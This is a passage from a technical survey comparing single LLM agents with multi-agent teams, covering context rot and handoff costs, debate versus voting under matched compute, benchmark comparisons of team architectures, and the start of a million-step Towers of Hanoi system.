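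With these numbers, which later researchers adopted as a standard test, the best straight-line rules cost about 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive number to +5 and every negative one to −5, the cost falls to about 0.40. The second controller then has almost no trouble, because noise of size 1 will hardly ever make +5 look like −5. The first controller is using its action to send a message. If it could tell the second controller the number directly, it wouldn't need to shift anything and the cost would be zero.

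So two parts may communicate through more than the messages a designer has allowed, since one can leave traces in whatever the other looks at. A lower bound that counts only messages would miss this channel.

### Reports of the same length

The current version of the paper by Ao and colleagues starts from a case that most of the theorems above leave out, in which the coordinator can go back to the records after reading the reports. A report may then be useful for settling the plan or for deciding where to look.

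Suppose two providers must be free in the same slot, out of 100 slots numbered 00 to 99, and each has exactly one free slot. Each specialist may report one digit. If both report the first digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible, and in the worst case the coordinator needs ten further checks of the form "is this provider free in slot 37?" If one reports the first digit and the other reports the last, only one slot can possibly match, and two checks always settle it. Both designs give away the same amount about each provider. (If all slots are equally likely, though, the design with two first digits needs fewer checks on average, because nine times out of ten the digits differ and there is nothing to check.)

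Their main illustration is a service centre with twelve appointments and staff for eleven. It needs an outside provider for any one of the twelve, and each appointment has its own record of compatible providers. A specialist reads each record and may send one yes-or-no answer, either to whether a particular provider, named in advance, is available or to whether any provider is. A "yes" to the first question completes the plan, but after a "yes" to the second, the coordinator must still open the record to get the provider's name.

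Which question is better depends on the odds. Suppose that in each record the named provider is available 10% of the time, only other providers are available 50% of the time, and nobody is available 40% of the time. If all twelve specialists answer the narrow question, at least one says "yes" 72% of the time. Otherwise the coordinator opens records until it finds an available provider. This takes 1.8 records on average, because each one still has a five-in-nine chance of containing an available provider. If all twelve answer the broad question, the coordinator nearly always has to open exactly one record. It does best when two specialists answer the broad question and ten answer the narrow one.

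| What the twelve specialists report | Plans completed from the reports alone | Records opened, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All: is this provider available? | 72% | 0.51 |
| All: is any provider available? | almost none | 1.00 |
| Ten the first, two the second | 65% | 0.39 |

Ao and colleagues prove that for a broad class of allocation problems the team needs only these two kinds of report, and that identical specialists may have to report different things for the team to do its best. A manager who judged the team by how often its reports settled the plan at once would choose the all-narrow design, and the team would do about 30% more reading than necessary. In other cases that Ao and colleagues construct, judging the team this way can multiply the work of finishing the job without limit.

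## When a chain of fresh workers beats one long run

The proof that a reader who sees everything never does worse than a team assumes that extra reading does no harm. But language models tend to make more mistakes as text piles up in their context, even on steps that need very little of that text. Developers call this context rot. A worker that starts from a short summary may therefore do better than one with the full history, even though the summary leaves things out. Anchan and Sen model the tradeoff between context rot and the information lost in summaries.

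### Two taxes

A task in their model is a chain of steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is

*g* = −ln(1 − ε).

For small failure rates, the loss is almost the same as the rate, so a 1% chance of failure gives a loss of about 0.01. If the steps fail independently and their losses add up to *G*, the chance that every step succeeds is e^(−*G*). A total loss of 0.7 means about a 50% chance of success.

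The loss of a step depends on how many tokens the model has in its context. A single agent starts with *c*₀ tokens of instructions and adds *k* tokens at every step, so it has *c*₀ + *kt* tokens at step *t*. In a chain that hands off after every step, each later worker has the instructions, a summary of *s* tokens and one step's material, however long the task has been running. The *attention tax* is the extra loss that the single agent has at step *t* because of its longer context:

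*a*ₜ = *g*(*c*₀ + *kt*) − *g*(*c*₀ + *s* + *k*).

The *handoff tax*, *h*, is the extra loss from working with a summary instead of the full history, after correcting for the difference in length. A chain of *L* steps has *L* − 1 handoffs, so it beats the single agent if

*a*₂ + *a*₃ + … + *a*_L > (*L* − 1)*h*.

Every handoff has the same tax, *h*, while the attention tax rises as the single agent's context fills. If the attention tax eventually exceeds *h*, there is a crossover length beyond which the chain always does better. If it never exceeds *h*, handing off after every step is never better than one long run.

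### One hundred transactions

The ledger example had 1,000 tokens of instructions, 400 per transaction and 300 per summary. Anchan and Sen add a loss per step of 0.002 plus 0.000005 for each token in the context, and a handoff tax of 0.02. They chose these three numbers as plausible values and did not measure them. A worker with a summary and one transaction has 1,700 tokens in its context and a loss of 0.0105, or about a 1% chance of failure. On the hundredth transaction, the single agent has a 19% chance of failure.

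The attention tax is 0.0005 at the second transaction and grows by 0.002 with each one after that. It exceeds the handoff tax from the twelfth transaction, but by then the chain has made ten handoffs, each with a handoff tax larger than the attention tax it avoided. The average attention tax over a ledger of *L* transactions is 0.001*L* − 0.0015, which exceeds 0.02 when *L* is more than 21.5. So the chain does better than one agent only on ledgers of 22 or more transactions.

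Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each worker handles *m* transactions, the handoff tax is *h*/*m* per transaction, and the worker's growing context adds about 0.001*m* per transaction. For a long ledger, the sum is smallest when *m* is the square root of 0.04/0.002, or about 4.5. The table shows the chance of getting a whole ledger right under the model.

| Transactions | One agent | Handoff after each transaction | Handoff after every five |
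|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

The crossover at 22 therefore applies only to a chain that hands off as often as possible. With the same numbers, two workers with a single handoff already beat one agent on a ledger of eight transactions.

### When the error curve is flat

If a model makes no more mistakes with a long context than with a short one, the attention tax is zero at every step. Each handoff then adds to the loss or leaves it unchanged, so no way of dividing the task beats the single agent at any length. Anchan and Sen point out that this is the case Tran and Kiela's theorem covers. The theorem and the ledger example are consistent because they assume different error curves.

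A rising curve doesn't always justify a handoff. Suppose the curve levels off, so that a fresh worker saves at most 0.015 per step. If the handoff tax is 0.02, handing off after every step is always worse than keeping one worker. But a worker that stays for several steps incurs the tax once and saves something on each step, until its context is as crowded as the previous worker's was at the handoff. Dividing a long task is worthwhile if these savings add up to more than one handoff tax.

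As its context grows, a model can stay about as accurate at one part of a task and get much worse at another. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. It got between 3.5% and 6% of the answers wrong at every length, with no trend. The instructions also asked for the answer on a final line in a set format. The model always included this line with the shortest context, but omitted it in 51 responses (25.5%) with the longest. The number was still correct in 47 of those 51. A program that looks for the line would count all 51 as failures, so whether it makes sense to divide this job depends on how strict the next program is. Repeating the instruction beside the question might be enough to fix the problem.

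### The test on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested the full model with gpt-oss-20b on artificial ledgers. Some entries returned money that an earlier entry had set aside, or undid an earlier deposit or withdrawal. They gave only the identifier of the earlier entry, which was three to twelve steps back, so gpt-oss-20b had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. The single agent worked through each ledger in one growing conversation. In the chain, each worker handled five transactions and then wrote a note of about 300 tokens with the balance, the money still set aside and the last twelve transactions.

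They measured the two taxes without using the chain's results. They measured the attention tax from the single agent's runs on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. Its failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, they ran twelve transactions on each of 100 other ledgers, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The model failed on 2.0% of steps with the note and 5.2% with the full history. After correcting for the shorter context, they estimated a handoff tax of 0.036.

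From these measurements, the model predicted a crossover at 10 transactions. The table compares its predictions with the results of both designs on the same ledgers. Because the error curve comes from the single agent's results, only the predictions for the chain are tested on separate data.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
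| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

A ledger counts as a success here if every step other than a percentage fee is right and every note passes on the balance unchanged. Anchan and Sen left fees out because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The chain succeeded more often than the single long run at all three lengths, and no prediction was off by more than nine points. The chain also reached the correct final balance more often, on 64 ledgers against 49 at the shortest length and on 10 against none at the longest.

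This is good evidence that dividing a task can improve quality, but it covers one small model and one task. Nobody tested ledgers near the predicted crossover, whose uncertainty range of about 6 to 27 transactions includes the shortest ledgers tested. Anchan and Sen also decided how to calculate the predictions only after all the runs were complete. The handoff tax is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so it could be zero.

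The task also suited handoffs unusually well. No entry referred back more than twelve steps, and the note had to list the last twelve transactions, so a correct note contained everything the next worker could need. A job where nobody knows beforehand what will matter would lose more at each handoff.

The two designs didn't use quite equal computation either. Both had the same allowance per step, but the chain's notes didn't count toward it. At 20 transactions, the chain wrote about 1,600 tokens per ledger and the single agent about 800. At 100 transactions, they wrote about the same amount, but the single agent processed ten times as much input as the chain because it reread its whole context at every step.

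### Long contexts or many steps

A model can do worse on longer tasks even if its error rate per step doesn't rise as the context grows. If every step has a 1% chance of failure however long the context is, a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time, and fresh workers would do no better. To find out whether dividing a task will help, one has to measure the effect of context length separately from the effect of the number of steps.

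Experiments suggest that context length is only part of the problem with long runs. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on coding tasks that need a series of dependent repairs. The average score fell from 83.4% at the shallowest level to 23.1% at the eighth, while the typical context a little more than doubled, from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth came by the fourth level, but scores kept falling afterward. Among runs with similar context lengths, deeper tasks were still harder.

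Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, went further and concluded that the decline comes from the number of steps, not the length of the context. Nine models worked through artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, such as tracking several account balances. When Mittal kept the context short by carrying forward only recent history and a record of the current state, success fell faster with the number of steps than when the models kept everything. This looks like a handoff tax on tasks too short for the attention tax to matter, as Anchan and Sen's model predicts below the crossover. The models were mostly small or old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It is still a reason to check what later steps need before cutting an agent's history.

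The kind of text in the context matters too. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four large open models answering hard questions by searching the web. As the searches went on, the models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer that their own reasoning marked as uncertain, long before their contexts were full. This happened more often in longer runs and, among runs of the same length, in those with a larger share of failed attempts. Telling the models to keep searching made almost no difference. With Qwen3.5, these endings fell only from 53.4% to 53.0% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web questions. Unlike a reminder, a fresh context removes the record of failed attempts.

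### One agent with several contexts

In Anchan and Sen's model, the next worker can be the same agent. An agent that writes itself a summary, clears its context and carries on has the same short context and the same handoff tax as a new worker. The model's results therefore depend on dividing the context, whether or not a second agent is involved.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, built an agent that works this way. When it meets a self-contained subtask, it opens a branch with its own instructions. When the branch finishes, the program replaces its steps in the context with a short report. After training, the main line of work on the web questions took about 8,000 tokens, although the agent had processed more than 100,000. Sun and colleagues say the method can be seen as a special kind of multi-agent system.

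One comparison ran the same 36-billion-parameter model as a folding agent and as a long-context agent, which worked in a single context of up to 327,000 tokens. On 150 research questions, the folding agent scored 42.0% before extra training and the long-context agent 47.8%. After training, they scored 62.0% and 54.0%. The model first had to learn where to divide its work, so the benefit of folding depends partly on design. Folding helped much less on software problems, where the trained folding agent scored 58.0% and the trained long-context agent 57.4%. Running several branches at once, as a team would, gave 61.3% on the research questions, about the same as running one at a time.

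Part of the gain comes from making more tool calls. Sun and colleagues' folding agent made 19 tool calls per research question, compared with 10 for the trained long-context agent. Xia and colleagues found the same when they compared seven ways of managing context. With Qwen3.5, folding raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 35.0% to 54.0% but used 57 tool calls per question instead of 22. With GLM-4.7, summarising the context whenever it reached a set length worked better than folding. On question sets where the models gave up less often, running the ordinary agent several times and discarding the uncertain answers did at least as well as managing the context, for the same number of tool calls.

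A folding agent is an integrated agent by the definition used here, because it keeps its aim throughout the task and chooses its own next steps. Context rot is therefore a reason to divide the context, but not a reason to prefer bounded services to an agent. It does weaken one argument for integration, that a single agent will do better with everything in its context.

### How long the advantage will last

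The newest models make far fewer errors when searching long texts. One common test hides eight similar passages in a long text and asks the model for a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March 2026 on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The error rate on this test fell from 63% to 4% in half a year.

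How well a model finds passages in a long context is a poor guide to how well it does other tasks there. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that padded abstract reasoning puzzles with thousands of unrelated ones, which lengthened the context from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.4, which had done so badly at finding passages, lost only 3.6 points, and GPT-5.5 lost 2.2. Neither drop was statistically significant. The main damage came from having a model repeatedly rewrite its stored lessons, which is a kind of handoff.

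Some recent models still lose accuracy as texts get longer. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a limited set of outputs. Its accuracy on questions about long texts was 93.5% when the texts were 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, but 74.5% at around 20,000 tokens. The language models tested alongside it also lost accuracy as the texts grew.

As models improve, giving each worker a summary instead of the full context should help less. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, compared a single agent working in one shared context with a team that followed the same plan but passed short messages between workers. In 18 comparisons, the team's advantage was largest when its messages kept nearly everything the next worker needed, especially with weaker models. When the messages lost some of this, the advantage shrank or reversed,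 especially with stronger models, which can find what they need in a cluttered context. The strongest of the three models tested was Qwen3.5-27B, well below the frontier.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as it neared its context limit, and that summarising earlier work in place didn't stop this. Its engineers instead cleared the context completely and started a new agent from a structured handoff document. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later cited the need for these resets as an example of a design assumption that can become outdated as models improve.

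The ledger example gives a rough idea of the effect of a flatter curve. If each token added a tenth as much loss, a chain that hands off after every transaction would overtake one agent at 202 transactions instead of 22. For two workers with one handoff, the crossover would rise only from 8 transactions to 21. On a ledger of 100 transactions, one agent would then get everything right 28% of the time, compared with 57% for a chain of workers handling ten transactions each. Dividing long tasks could therefore still help for some time after the curve looks nearly flat on short ones.

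The handoff tax is falling too. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search its earlier contexts, so a detail missing from the notes isn't lost. If both taxes become very small, splitting the work across several contexts instead of using one will make little difference to quality.

### A theorem that favours teams

*On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems to favour teams much more strongly. In its model, a task has a depth *d*, the number of consecutive steps, and a width *w*, the number of different skills each step needs. An agent that applies each skill correctly with probability *q* completes a step with probability *σ* = *q*ʷ and the whole task with probability *σ*ᵈ.

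A team of *N* agents attempts every step. If at least one of them gets it right, a selector picks the right answer with probability *r*. In the form that the proofs use, the team's chance of completing the task is

(*r*[1 − (1 − *σ*)ᴺ])ᵈ.

Suppose each agent gets 90% of steps right, there are three agents, and the selector is 95% reliable. The team then gets about 94.9% of steps right. Over 10 steps, the team succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. Over 50 steps, the team succeeds 7.3% of the time and a single agent 0.5%, so the team is 14 times as likely to succeed. Tang and colleagues proved that this relative advantage grows without limit as depth increases. It also grows with width, because extra attempts help more on harder steps, but for any given depth it levels off.

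The theorem covers only cases where the team is already better at a single step. If the selector is only 85% reliable, the team gets 84.9% of steps right and falls further behind the single agent as the task gets longer. The theorem also assumes that the agents fail independently. If all three copies share the same outcome half the time, the team's success rate per step drops from 94.9% to 90.2%, which removes almost all of its advantage.

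The unlimited growth depends on the selector choosing after every step. The system that completed a million-step puzzle did this by voting. If the agents compare only their finished answers, the chance that at least one is right is at most three times the chance for one agent, no matter how many steps the task has.

Tang and colleagues compared one Qwen2.5-32B model with debating teams of four to six copies, one of which wrote the final answer. On 900 mathematics problems and on essays that had to include given keywords, the teams' advantage grew with task depth and width, but more with depth. The essays were of similar quality, and the single agent lost points mainly because it left out keywords more often.

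Neither the experiments nor the theorem gives the team and the single agent equal computation. In the theorem, three agents make three calls per step, plus the selector's, while the single agent makes one. The theorem also leaves out handoffs and any decline in performance as the context fills, so Anchan and Sen classify it as a result about repeated attempts, not about dividing work. If the single agent could also attempt each step three times and use the same selector, the formula would give it the same score as the team.

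## Experiments that compare one model with a team

Tang and colleagues' formula gives a team extra attempts that the single agent doesn't get, and many experiments do the same. When five copies of a model debate a question for three rounds, the model answers it 15 times, and in the second and third rounds each copy reads what the other four wrote. If researchers compare this team with one answer from one copy, they can't tell whether the debate or the extra attempts helped.

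### Extra attempts

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, an audit of such comparisons, works out how many separate answers a debate is worth in tokens. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, the number is

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt (question plus answer). For five agents, three rounds and an *r* of 0.2, this comes to 15 + 8 = 23 answers. A fair opponent for the team is therefore one model that answers the question 23 times, without seeing its earlier answers, and goes with the most common one.

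The audit includes a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 pairings of a model with a set of questions. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five copies of the model 71.5%, and a vote among the debaters' opening answers, given before they had read one another's, 74.7%. Discussion therefore lost about three of the nearly eight percentage points that the extra attempts had gained.

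The voters here used less computation than the debaters, but this doesn't undermine the comparison if the vote wins. A single model that does as well as a team with the same resources or fewer is enough to show that the team has no advantage, while showing that the team does have one requires giving the single model at least as many resources.

### Nine studies re-examined

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to 516 team configurations from nine published studies, including Tran and Kiela's. On average, the teams scored 3.2 percentage points below a single answer from one model and 4.2 points below votes or budget-matched single agents. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but tied or lost 53 of these when compared with a vote. In all eight studies that used a vote or a matched budget, the teams scored lower on average.

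These averages probably make teams look worse than they are. One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and without it the gap between teams and a single answer almost disappears. Where the original studies matched thinking tokens or steps, teams trailed by only 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so they aren't a random sample. There is good evidence that teams of copies seldom gain much from talking, but weaker evidence that talking does harm. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) also found that a team tuned by automated search did no better than a similarly tuned single agent when both made the same number of model calls. When the team used two to three times the computation, it only tied the single agent, and both scored 0.739.

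One reason talking might do harm is that agents persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents are right before a round, the share afterward is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

and over many rounds it approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, the limit is 60%. Agents that start at 40% rise to 50% after one round, and agents that start at 80% fall to 70%. Real agents' chances of changing their minds surely depend on how many others disagree, which this model ignores.

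In the audit's own experiment, five copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated 250 hard multiple-choice questions. They got 56.7% right using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% using about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is within the noise. But the debaters unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

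In another part of the experiment, the agents had a reason to talk because each saw only some of the information needed to choose among four candidates scored on ten criteria. All five agents saw the same four criteria, and each also saw two of the other six. The wrong candidate led by six points in every agent's view, but the right one led by six when all ten criteria were counted. A single copy that saw all ten criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time, using 777 tokens. The debating team used about 23,600 tokens and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Debaters who received messages about a different problem did slightly better, at 24.8%.

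The missing information was only a few numbers per agent, so the interface could easily have carried it. But in 94% of the problems, at least one agent left out some of its private criteria. A larger model might well do better, but the result shows that agents can fail to pass on information even when the interface has room for it.

The audit also lists the cases where teams did better. In one study, debate beat voting by one to three points, as did having one copy of the model merge the others' answers, but the budgets were only roughly comparable. In Tran and Kiela's tests, teams did better when the models had just 100 thinking tokens. The other two cases are more instructive because the task divided naturally in one and an expert had designed the team in the other.

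### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these experiments. It tested 260 configurations, which combined up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures on six benchmarks. The architectures were a single agent and four kinds of team, each with three workers. In independent teams, the workers never communicated, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the workers debated with each other. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct exchange between workers.

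The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by a single agent and by two of the four kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent workers | Workers with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
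| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Compared with the single agent, the largest gain was 80.8%, on financial analysis with a coordinator, and the largest loss was 70.0%, on planning with independent workers. The average change across all six benchmarks was −0.3%.

The financial questions require the kind of work a junior analyst does, such as assessing a merger. A single agent searched the news, then looked through company filings one after another, and covered too little material. In a coordinated team, one worker handled the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effects on operations. Each worker could do its part without the others' findings, and the coordinator needed only their conclusions.

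In the planning tasks, an agent has to make an item in the game Minecraft from the materials it has. A single agent took three turns to make a diorite wall. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one worker to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes one step, and every worker can see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do. The team used much of its budget on messages about a job whose steps had to be done in order.

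Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that four common kinds of team are bad at work that has to proceed in order, which is evidence that such work requires an integrated agent in the quality sense of "require". It doesn't quite show that the planning task is indivisible. One worker could make the first move, then hand the rest to another with a short note of the recipe and current inventory, and almost nothing would be lost. The handoff wouldn't help, because these tasks are much too short for context rot to matter, unlike the long ledgers on which a chain of fresh workers did better.

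The budgets are also a problem. Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens and the maximum number of steps, but their listed settings allow a single agent ten steps and a centralised team up to 45 (five rounds in which three workers take three steps each). On average, the single agents took 7.2 turns and the centralised teams took 27.7. Some of the teams' gain on financial analysis may therefore come from having more turns to look things up. Their losses on planning are more convincing, since they lost despite taking more turns.

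### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 results. In it, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*s*,

where *s* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when *s* is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

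It is plausible that a better single agent leaves less for a team to add. Tests on three newer models fit this. GPT-5.2 alone answered 45% of the web questions, and its best team answered 48%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash alone got 36% and 34%, and their best teams got 50% and 48%. (The best of four teams, chosen after the scores are in, will look a little better than it is.)

The evidence for the exact threshold is much weaker. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so they are far from independent. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the *p*-value of the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The term involving single-agent scores that remained clearly significant shows only that teams also do well on tasks where a single agent does well. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Debating teams improved slightly on the office tasks, where the single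 agent already scored 63%, and centralised teams did worse on the command-line tasks, where it scored 34%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for a break at 45% in the audited results and found none.

The full equation has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). An equation with only four parameters, built from the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost no predictive power. The full equation correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the configurations held out of the fitting. But for all three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best.

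Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These factors estimate, from the records of each run, the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not how many more mistakes a team makes. Independent workers failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. So checking the workers' results helps, but by much less than the amplification factors suggest.

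### Who designs the team

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design teams automatically with a vote among five answers from one model. The vote did as well or better on most benchmarks, often at a tenth of the price. On graduate-level science questions, for example, GPT-5 scored 87.4% by voting, for $46. Teams designed by MAS-Zero, one of the six systems, scored 86.8% and cost $637, including the search for a good design. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where MAS-Zero raised GPT-5's score from 33.9% to 38.2% at 11 times the price.

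Many of the automated designs amounted to voting among several answers. The AFlow system searches for good arrangements of model calls, and half of the 14 designs it chose just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In another system, agents with different expert roles agreed unanimously and immediately in more than 90% of cases when they ran on GPT-5. With GPT-4o, giving all the agents the same generic role made them slightly more accurate.

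These results could mean that the benchmark tasks are hard to split into parts, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built one that splits easily. Each problem contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. In one example, an investor has made $957 on completed trades that cost about $52,600 and has sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84 without having bought them yet. To finish 1% ahead overall, this investor must buy the shares at $189.67 or less, so the next step is to find the first day the price was that low. The answer is the investor with the earliest such day. Each investor's calculation is independent of the others, and the only result needed from it is a date.

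In the expert's design, one model call turns the question into a list of investors and targets. For each investor, one worker finds the relevant prices and another does the arithmetic using only the extracted figures. An ordinary program starts the workers, processes the investors in parallel and compares the dates.

| Model | Vote among five answers | Best automated team | Expert's team |
|---|---|---|---|
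| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 63.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% | 22.6% |

With GPT-5, the whole test cost $555 for the expert's team, $478 for the vote and $910 for the best automated team. The good division that the automated systems missed cost little more than the vote, which is strong evidence for the design sense of "require".

Part of the gain of almost 40 points comes from a tool the single model didn't have, a program that compares the dates without error. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, a fair test would give both sides the same tools. The researchers also designed the task to suit a team and wrote the winning division of it themselves. Real tasks rarely have such a clearly marked structure.

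### One agent with a library of skills

Another approach is to keep the expert's division but give all the roles to one agent. The skills study did this by putting each team's whole procedure into a single call to GPT-4o-mini, which cut tokens by 54%. On mathematics problems, for instance, the model had to write one section breaking down the problem, one solving it and one checking the solution. Switching from the team to the single call lowered accuracy from 94% to 92% on mathematics and raised it from 84% to 88% on questions that draw on several documents. Both designs scored 100% on programming, but that test only checked that the code was valid Python, so it is weak evidence that the designs perform equally well.

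*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* also limits this conversion to teams whose agents all use the same model, see the same history, and send messages that can be put in a sequence. A debate between opponents, a team whose members hold private information, and a set of independent attempts can't be converted faithfully. One call can't replace a vote, because the value of a vote comes from attempts that don't see one another.

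The larger difficulty is choosing a skill from a long list. The study gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o between five and 200 skills and asked which one a request called for. The results fit the formula

accuracy = *α* / (1 + (*n*/*κ*)^*γ*),

where *n* is the number of skills. For GPT-4o-mini, *κ* is about 92 and *γ* about 1.7, with *α*, the accuracy on short lists, close to 97%. Accuracy is therefore about 90% with 20 skills, half its starting value with 92, and 20% with 200.

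Most errors in choosing a skill come from skills that are similar. With 20 distinct skills, both models always chose correctly. When half of the 20 were near-duplicates of the others, such as "compute the average" beside "calculate the sum", accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Sorting the skills into categories and choosing a category first helped in early tests.

This matters for Drexler's proposal because his coordinator has to choose from a far larger collection of services, many of them close substitutes. The two models are old, and a search program could shorten the list before a model chooses. But a coordinator that picks the wrong service one time in ten will rarely complete a task that needs 20 services, since 0.9²⁰ is about 12%.

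### Small and specialised models

Nearly all these teams consist of copies of one general model, so the experiments don't test narrow systems. Drexler's 2025 essay describes large general models directing small specialised ones. The closest thing to a test of that arrangement is a side experiment in which Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web questions. A centralised all-GPT-5 team got 34% right. With GPT-5 as the coordinator and the much smaller GPT-5 nano as the workers, the score fell to 19%. With the roles reversed, it was 21%. In the model families of all three companies, a weak coordinator with strong workers beat a strong coordinator with weak workers by two to five percentage points.

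That is discouraging for a design that puts most of the ability at the top, but GPT-5 nano is a small general model with no special training for searching the web, so it isn't a specialist like Digits' bookkeeping model. Kim and colleagues leave teams of specially trained models to future work. Their debating teams, by contrast, did well even when one model was weaker. Two copies of GPT-5 and one of GPT-5 nano got 56% right, compared with 50% when GPT-5 filled every role.

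Combining weaker general models into a team hasn't made up for their weakness either. On the science questions in Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered each question once and scored 87.1% for a total of $7.24, while a team of GPT-4o agents scored 53.0% for $7.90. Mixing models to get more varied mistakes barely helped in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment. Two small models from different companies made less similar errors than two copies of the same model, but a mixed vote was only 0.3 points more accurate, which is within the noise.

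Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and it is hard to predict how newer ones will change the results. A team has less to add when a single agent can do more, as the 45% rule suggests, but stronger agents may also make better use of a well-divided task. The benefit of dividing the work can differ even between models of the same generation. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct, did better when it split the work into subgoals if it used Gemini 3, but worse if it used GPT-5 or either of two Claude 4.5 models.

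The expert's team on the share-price task is the closest of these designs to a set of bounded services, because its workers had narrow assignments and an ordinary program coordinated them. But when GPT-4o filled the same roles, dividing the work barely improved the results, because the workers kept misreading prices and making arithmetic errors.

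## Large problems that AI systems solved by dividing them

GPT-4o's workers failed on the share-price task because nothing caught their mistakes. A designer can instead expect mistakes and build the system to remove them before they reach the next worker. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, MAKER, which made more than a million consecutive moves in a puzzle without an error.

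### One move at a time

The puzzle, Towers of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

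In MAKER, each model call makes one move. It receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position for the next call. Twenty disks on three pegs have about 3.5 billion possible positions, so 32 bits are enough to record one.

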